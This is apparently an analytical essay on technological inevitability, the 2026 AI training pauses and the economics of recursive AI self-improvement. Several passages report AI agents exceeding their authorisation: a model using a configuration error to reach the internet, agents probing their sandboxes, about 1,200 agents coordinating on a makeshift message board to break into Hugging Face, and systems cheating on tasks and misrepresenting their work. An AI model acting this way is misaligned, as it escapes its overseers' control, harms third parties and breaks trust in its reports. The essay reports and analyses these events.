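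These cases show that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult's process would still have made aluminium cheap. But both men had electricity and belonged to one scientific community, where they could draw on the same chemistry, so their coincidence is little evidence of what a different community would have invented. The telephone may not have been invented independently, because a patent examiner later swore that he had shown Gray's papers to Bell. He had earlier sworn the opposite, and historians disagree about which statement to believe.

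A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out everything that nobody discovered. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. He compared the result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied.

| People who reach for the same apple, or make the same discovery | Apples expected by chance | Merton's cases |
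|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not included |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 34 |

The figures match fairly well, even though over a third of the apples stay on the tree. So multiple discoveries can be common even when people miss many possible discoveries. But with five times as many pickers, only about 7 apples in 1,000 would be left. The second premise is therefore plausible for inventions that many skilled people are looking for, and much weaker for the rest.

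Timing is another problem. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's chip sales that by about 2020 there was enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. But chip sales partly reflected earlier decisions to invest in AI. Drago adds that Google chose to publish the design such models depend on, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors didn't expect a return. Other inventions took far longer than two years. The flying shuttle, which let weavers work much faster, needed little more than wood and string, but John Kay invented it only in 1733, after people had been weaving for thousands of years.

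### Separate civilisations, similar inventions

For the third premise, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigation, street grids, money, monumental buildings, the concept of zero, and kings with tax officials.

Much of this similarity comes from using broad categories. Aztec farmers planted maize with digging sticks, while Spanish farmers ploughed wheat fields with oxen, and both count as "intensive agriculture". Aztec money was largely cacao beans and cotton cloth. The list also omits that the Aztecs had no iron tools, ploughs or gunpowder, and that Spaniards had learned about zero from Arabic mathematics, which took it from India. The comparison is really between the Old World and the Americas, so it provides one pair of cases, not a separate test for each country.

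Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that different civilisations made independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built long paved roads. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

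He takes this as evidence that civilisations choose which technologies to develop, but there is no known evidence that the Aztecs considered handcarts and rejected them. Europeans had carts for thousands of years but seem to have made little use of wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, probably without ever deciding against them. The lack of such vehicles is weak evidence of choice, though it is good evidence that useful inventions don't always appear quickly.

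The order of invention also varied. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, people went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people without writing and kept records on knotted strings. But in several separate regions, people built large cities only after they took up farming. The broad sequence from farming to cities looks hard to avoid, but much of what happened along the way could apparently have gone differently.

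### When an early choice becomes permanent

Even when several designs would work, people may settle on one and find it hard to change. In the early 1950s, the American navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that most of the world's nuclear power stations use that design because of this head start, not because it had been proven superior. Britain and Canada developed other kinds, which also supplied electricity for decades.

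Early purchases can lock in a technology because costs fall as production accumulates, a pattern known as Wright's law. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and the first water-cooled reactor costs 100 while the first of a rival design would cost 90. If the navy has already bought eight water-cooled reactors, the eighth cost 51. No electricity company will then pay 90 for the first rival reactor, even though the eighth would cost only 46.

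Barnett and colleagues claim only that people will develop "roughly" the same technologies, so they could count all reactors as one technology. But a reactor's design affects what happens when its cooling fails, and people living nearby may care about that more than anything else. Describing a technology more loosely makes it look more inevitable, but people then learn less from the claim about what they can still decide.

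### Who has refused a useful technology?

The fourth premise matters most, because people could refuse full automation even if the order of invention were fixed. Three cases often come up in this debate.

| Technology | Who refused it | For how long | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted gun-making | From 1607 until the 1850s | Swords and bows |
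| Nuclear power | Voters in Austria and Italy, and governments in Denmark and Germany | Since 1978 in Austria, and since 2023 in Germany | Coal, gas and hydropower, and later wind and solar power |
| Cloning people | Dozens of governments and most scientists | Since the late 1990s | Fertility treatment, and stem cells made from adult cells |

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the Japanese case famous. Portuguese visitors brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Perrin argued that the warrior class later went back to swords, partly because guns let an untrained peasant kill a skilled warrior. But the historian David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept many guns, mainly to protect crops from wild animals. Lords also kept guns in their armouries.

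So the Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped improving them during two centuries of peace. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's guns were far out of date, and its rulers hurried to buy and make modern ones. This fits Dafoe's mechanism well, because the restrictions lasted until a dangerous rival appeared. Still, if this was only a delay, it lasted 250 years, longer than most states survive.

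Historians dispute how much of the refusal of nuclear power was a choice. Austrians clearly made one when they built a complete nuclear power station and then voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on. In the United States, people often blame the decline in reactor building on protests and stricter rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But electricity companies were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand grew more slowly. Safety rules were one reason for the higher costs, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Refusal in one country didn't stop others from using nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it, and in 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's plan to abandon it.

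Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, since a cloned child has to grow up, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. It may not even have been feasible in practice. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, 79 embryos produced two surviving animals. The United States has no federal law against cloning a baby, so danger and lack of demand may have done as much as bans to prevent it.

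Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons, which have no equally powerful substitute, as a harder test. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But none of the major powers has given them up, and many countries without them rely on an ally that has them. Governments have greatly limited these weapons without eliminating them, so "inevitable" doesn't describe the outcome very well.

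Their other examples are attempts to control printing, British textile machinery and encryption. These show that it's hard to keep a technology from people who want it, but not that a society can't refuse one, since British manufacturers were using the machines that their government wouldn't let them export. Some controls also lasted for centuries, as when China kept the secret of making silk from spreading west.

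### Steering without refusing

Drago's main objection is that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. If people adopt a technology, Mechanize could say it had a decisive advantage, and if they don't, Mechanize could say it lacked one or that not enough time has passed. This is a fair criticism of the historical examples. A better test would estimate a technology's advantage before anyone knew who would adopt it, and set a deadline for adoption.

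Drago thinks people can steer technology by developing a better alternative early. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when both were expensive, production grew, and costs fell until both could compete with fossil fuels. (He puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, but the worldwide share is nearer a third.) This is strong evidence that public choices can change the order in which technologies become useful. But most buyers adopted solar power only once it was cheap, so competition still decided how far it spread.

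Drago wants engineers to do the same for AI that assists people. He argues that their choices matter because very few people can advance AI, and cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and then raised the offer by half. He also has a business interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people in work. The comparison with solar power may not hold, though. Electricity is the same whether it comes from sunlight or coal, so the cheaper source can replace the other. An assisted worker still needs a wage, which the owner of a fully automatic system doesn't have to pay. Assistive AI would need some lasting advantage, such as better judgement or customers who prefer dealing with people.

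Drago also argues that if Mechanize really believed automation was inevitable, it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. This is less convincing, because someone who expects cancer to be cured eventually can still have good reason to want the cure ten years sooner.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the argument ignores humanity's capacity to act as a group. People coordinate badly now, but they may get better at it, and a civilisation that could act intentionally could choose its technologies. He expects a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who build AI that makes human labour worthless. His objection identifies the weak point in the argument from competition, because the people who refuse the technology in the example lose only if they can't restrain those who adopt it. But it doesn't show that people will learn to coordinate in time.

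### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to test this themselves.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | September 2026 | Training resumed on 1 October |
| The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | Anthropic moved the start to January 2027 |

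OpenAI paused training after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

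OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's successor came out nearly two months later.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable.

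Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

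These pauses show that companies can stop for weeks even when stopping puts them at a disadvantage. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". But Barnett and colleagues never denied that people could delay AI, and neither company has permanently given up a capability. Their rivals haven't stopped. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, describes very positive reactions to Google's new model, Gemini Neon.

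### Calls for a slower race

The companies have also asked for limits that would apply to everyone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026) list the obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

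Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI published more detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

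By early December, these calls had produced no new laws, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply and small ones couldn't. A company that asks for regulation may well gain from it, just as Mechanize gains if engineers think automation is inevitable.

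Amodei believes the risks of AI depend heavily on people's choices, but he calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This is the mechanism Dafoe describes, and Amodei is caught up in it himself. He thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies had to wait 90 days after each new model, three models would take about nine months longer, which could use up most or all of that lead. This is a worst case, since companies could do other useful work while they waited, and Chinese companies might slow down too.

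Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for going much further. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

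In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer would separate two objections that Amodei makes together, that a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable. A treaty that inspectors could enforce would remove the first objection but not the second, which would apply even without competition.

Governments could probably enforce a limit on advanced AI more easily than one on guns or printing presses. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and TSMC makes most of the chips they need. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so governments would probably have to watch more companies over time.

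## Machines that run and improve themselves

Autonomy of operation is the degree to which machines run, repair and improve themselves without human decisions. A society could leave machines to operate its technologies and still keep full control over which ones it develops.

### From the governor to the AI agent

Engineers have built this kind of autonomy into machines gradually. The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* quotes the writer Isaac Asimov, who compared a chipped pebble, which stays in the hand, with a spear, which nobody controls after the throw. We can distinguish five degrees:

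1. **Running.** The machine keeps working after someone starts it.
2. **Correcting errors.** It compares its results with a target and adjusts.
3. **Choosing means.** People give it a goal, and it works out the steps.
4. **Making copies.** It produces more machines like itself.
5. **Designing successors.** It produces better machines than itself.

James Watt began fitting governors to his steam engines in 1788. The engine spins two metal balls. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. The governor corrects errors in the engine's speed, but a person has to decide what that speed should be.

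From the 1890s, the American company Draper sold automatic looms that replaced empty bobbins while running and stopped if a thread broke. One weaver could look after about twice as many looms as before, but still had to mend the broken threads. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine, which read the movements of its cutter from punched tape. It could cut a different shape when given a new tape, so it was more flexible than a loom, but it was hardly more autonomous, because a person had worked out the movements beforehand.

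AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as code editors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to use them. Until 2023 its staff wrote code themselves. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited code directly, sometimes whole files.

| | Running | Correcting errors | Choosing means | Making copies | Designing successors |
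|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Yes | Speed only | No | No | No |
| Automatic loom | Until a thread breaks | A few | No | No | No |
| Numerically controlled tool | Until the program ends | Position of the cutter | No | Only some parts | No |
| AI agents | Often for hours | Many, but not reliably | Yes | Software only | Part of the work |

More autonomous machines aren't necessarily more reliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let them choose their methods, but it hadn't authorised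 any of this.

### Land's runaway circuit

The governor is an example of negative feedback, which keeps a system close to a fixed state. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the British philosopher Nick Land contrasts it with positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. He thinks modern history is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other on. As the circuit tightens, he writes, it gains "autonomy, or automation", and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks people are running out of time to decide anything, because deliberation doesn't speed up along with change.

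Part of this is ordinary economic history, as in the historian David Landes's account of the Industrial Revolution, which The Technium quotes. Textile machines created demand for steam engines, which needed coal and iron, and making iron took more coal. Manufacturers also had to move their goods, which led to railways and steamships. These used still more coal and iron, and opened new markets for factories.

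Three of Land's claims are testable. The first, that commerce and industry reinforce each other, has plenty of support. The second, that the process keeps speeding up, doesn't fit the United States very well, because growth in income per person levelled off there long ago. The third is that people make a shrinking share of the decisions. Researchers could test this by counting the purchases, trades or experiments that go ahead without anyone's approval, but Land offers no count. Automation alone doesn't amount to autonomy in his sense, because a mill owner still decides whether to buy an automatic loom.

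The rest of Land's account is metaphysics. Tyler explains in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* that Land came to describe a "Capital-AI" that doesn't fully exist yet but already selects the path by which it will emerge. It's hard to imagine any observation that could distinguish this from many firms seeking profit. The apparent influence of the future also has an ordinary explanation, since people who expect powerful AI invest in it and so make it more likely. Land's own word for fictions that help to make themselves true, "hyperstition", describes this well enough without anything travelling backwards in time.

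Land also protects his theory by defining capital to include anything that can consistently accelerate society, so even a socialist government that sped up technology would count as capital. Tyler objects that this way of writing hides workers, laws and colonial violence behind an impersonal process, although he thinks Land captures a real feeling that history no longer moves at a human pace.

Positive feedback normally meets a limit. British coal output, for example, peaked in 1913 at about 290 million tonnes and has since fallen almost to zero, though world output kept rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that better AI may make AI research more productive, but that slow experiments, human decisions, diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, energy or data could still limit growth.

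Positive feedback can fade even without an outside limit. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 80% as large. The improvements are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total never exceeds 5. If each is instead 10% larger than the last, the total grows without limit. The two totals are fairly close after five rounds, at 3.4 and 6.1, but after twenty they are 4.9 and 57.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI research and calls it a "reproduction number", as in epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, improvements compound. AI research could pass this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. It could also progress quickly for other reasons without passing the threshold.

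### When automated research speeds itself up

AI systems that can do research might restart the population loop, which weakened when richer people chose to have fewer children. People often call this "recursive self-improvement", but METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) points out that they mean different things by it. Some count any feedback from AI to AI research, a standard loose enough to include early steam engines, which burned coal and pumped water out of coal mines. Others require feedback strong enough for superexponential growth, or AI that improves itself without human help.

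Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a more precise condition. They suppose that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so that progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. The condition depends on

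*r* = doublings of software for each doubling of all the research ever done

One doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research. Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast, so

length of the next doubling = length of the last × 2^(1/*r*)/2

Each doubling takes the same amount of time if *r* is exactly 1, and less time than the last if *r* is above 1.

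| Doubling | Length if *r* = 1.1 | Length if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 28 days | 32 days |
| 5th | 23 days | 41 days |
| 10th | 17 days | 60 days |
| 20th | 9 days | 130 days |

With *r* at 1.1, an endless series of doublings would fit into about 16 months, so *r* has to fall before then. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the chips can run, but nobody knows how far away that is. With *r* at 0.9, progress slows down from the start, but software still doubles almost nine times in the first year, becoming about 450 times as good. So the condition determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but progress could be very fast for a while either way.

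Bloom and colleagues estimated how quickly ideas become harder to find (*β*). In the simple form of Jones's model, *r* is 1/*β*, so their estimates give an *r* of about 0.3 for the American economy, 0.14 for corn seed and 5 for computer chips. Automated research would therefore speed itself up if AI software resembles chips in this respect, but not if it resembles corn seed.

The available estimates for AI software fall between the two. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

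These estimates come from years when researchers were also getting many more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. Some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. They put the probability of a software explosion at 30% to 60% if AI can do all the research and people don't slow it down.

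### The tasks that machines can't do

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with looms and steam engines. They take their main objection to explosive growth from the economist William Baumol. Growth, they write, may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

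The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with televisions and health care. Televisions have become cheap because manufacturers have become much better at making them. But televisions can't replace nurses, so people spend a growing share of their income on services that have hardly become more efficient, and this slows overall growth.

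The same applies to research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over some of the work.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

Most of the disagreement concerns the last two rows. Eth and Davidson start their calculation from full automation, while Aghion and colleagues' argument applies as long as any essential task remains to be automated. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these tasks "weak links" and notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

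Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones's model, machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, half of them would still need people after 34 years. Jones bases the figure on a century of history, but Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more general-purpose than earlier machines. How general-purpose AI will be seems the right question to argue about, because a machine that can learn any task would break the historical pattern, while one that is good only at coding might not.

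More copies of an AI system don't necessarily help with the hardest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers, but only greater capability removes the bottlenecks created by tasks that AI can't do.

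Some bottlenecks would remain even if AI could do every intellectual task. Researchers have to test their ideas, and by one estimate 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they have to, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments how large models will behave.

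Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Eth and Davidson reply that AI could make training more efficient and so shorten it. If the first run took two months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But companies would have to use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training rather than to improve the next model.

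Bottlenecks could also turn a lasting acceleration into a series of spurts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose training consists of two processes. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one almost free, training becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until someone makes progress on the other. The stall gives researchers a good reason to work on that other process, so the pattern could become a true cycle, with each slowdown helping to bring on the next spurt.

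Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might speed up only in a narrow range of tasks. An agent can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, but not whether a medicine is safe. AI research could therefore speed itself up for some time without making the rest of technology advance much faster.

### Measurements of AI and AI research

METR's task horizons give the clearest sign of acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days overall since 2019. METR then corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Britain's AI Security Institute has since put the doubling time at a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The newest models exceed the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

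The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The best score has kept rising at close to that pace, reaching 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On this index, progress sped up once and then held steady. But the points have no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could still mean exponential growth in what AI can do.

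Anthropic measures the automation of research more directly, reporting that its AI model, Claude, led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. (Chan and colleagues date the first figure to March.) Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

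Cunningham and colleagues collect many other measures, and Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents.

| Measure | Change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Longer code isn't necessarily better |
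| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents | From near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Spending is an input, not a result |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than people | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic tested its own models |
| Workers' estimates of how much AI multiplies their output | 1.4 to 2 in a METR survey, about 4 at Anthropic | People are poor judges of this |

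In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to distrust workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to check whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It could if

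return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of software on AI > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the effect of software on AI at 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. The effect of AI on research therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

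The actual figure seems to be lower. The best available Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025, when Anthropic introduced its coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is an overestimate, and AI's effect on research as a whole should be smaller still, because research also depends on experiments.

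But the result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If staff had become only twice as productive, however, the actual figure would be about 4%.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the last eight made it another 3.1 times as productive, the average would still be about 9% per point, but each of the last eight would add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. METR, where two of them work, calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

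Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI research hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. If its staff do produce four times as much, something other than their output must be limiting progress.

Forecasts differ widely. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. METR surveyed experts and experienced forecasters in August 2025. They gave an 8% to 20% chance that a broad measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, but the survey took place before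 most of the increases in the table.

### What still depends on people

Even an AI system that designed its own successor would need people to supply most of what the successor runs on.

**Chips.** AI can help design better chips, but building a factory to make them takes years, and the most advanced factories depend on a few suppliers. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a software explosion would have to outpace the supply of chips or happen without more of them.

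Data centres need electricity, land and the consent of people living nearby. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. Better AI can bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to build better AI. This adds another loop to the one between AI and research, but it also has a limit. An industry that spent 1% of a country's output and tripled its spending every year would be spending 81% of that output after four years, and couldn't triple its spending again.

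**Permission.** Companies decide whether to let AI change their models, and governments can restrict them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training for safety reasons, so AI self-improvement still depends on human approval. That approval is a weaker check if people can't understand the work they are approving, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose the expertise they need to find mistakes as they hand over more of the work to AI.

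Eth and Davidson suggest that people might also restrict AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and relax the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and eased COVID lockdowns. Progress would then speed up and slow down in a true cycle.

Watt's governor works because it reacts quickly, whereas legislation often takes a year or more. In the example where *r* is 1.1, software would double more than 21 times in the first year, so people would need to agree on the restrictions and how to enforce them before the acceleration began.
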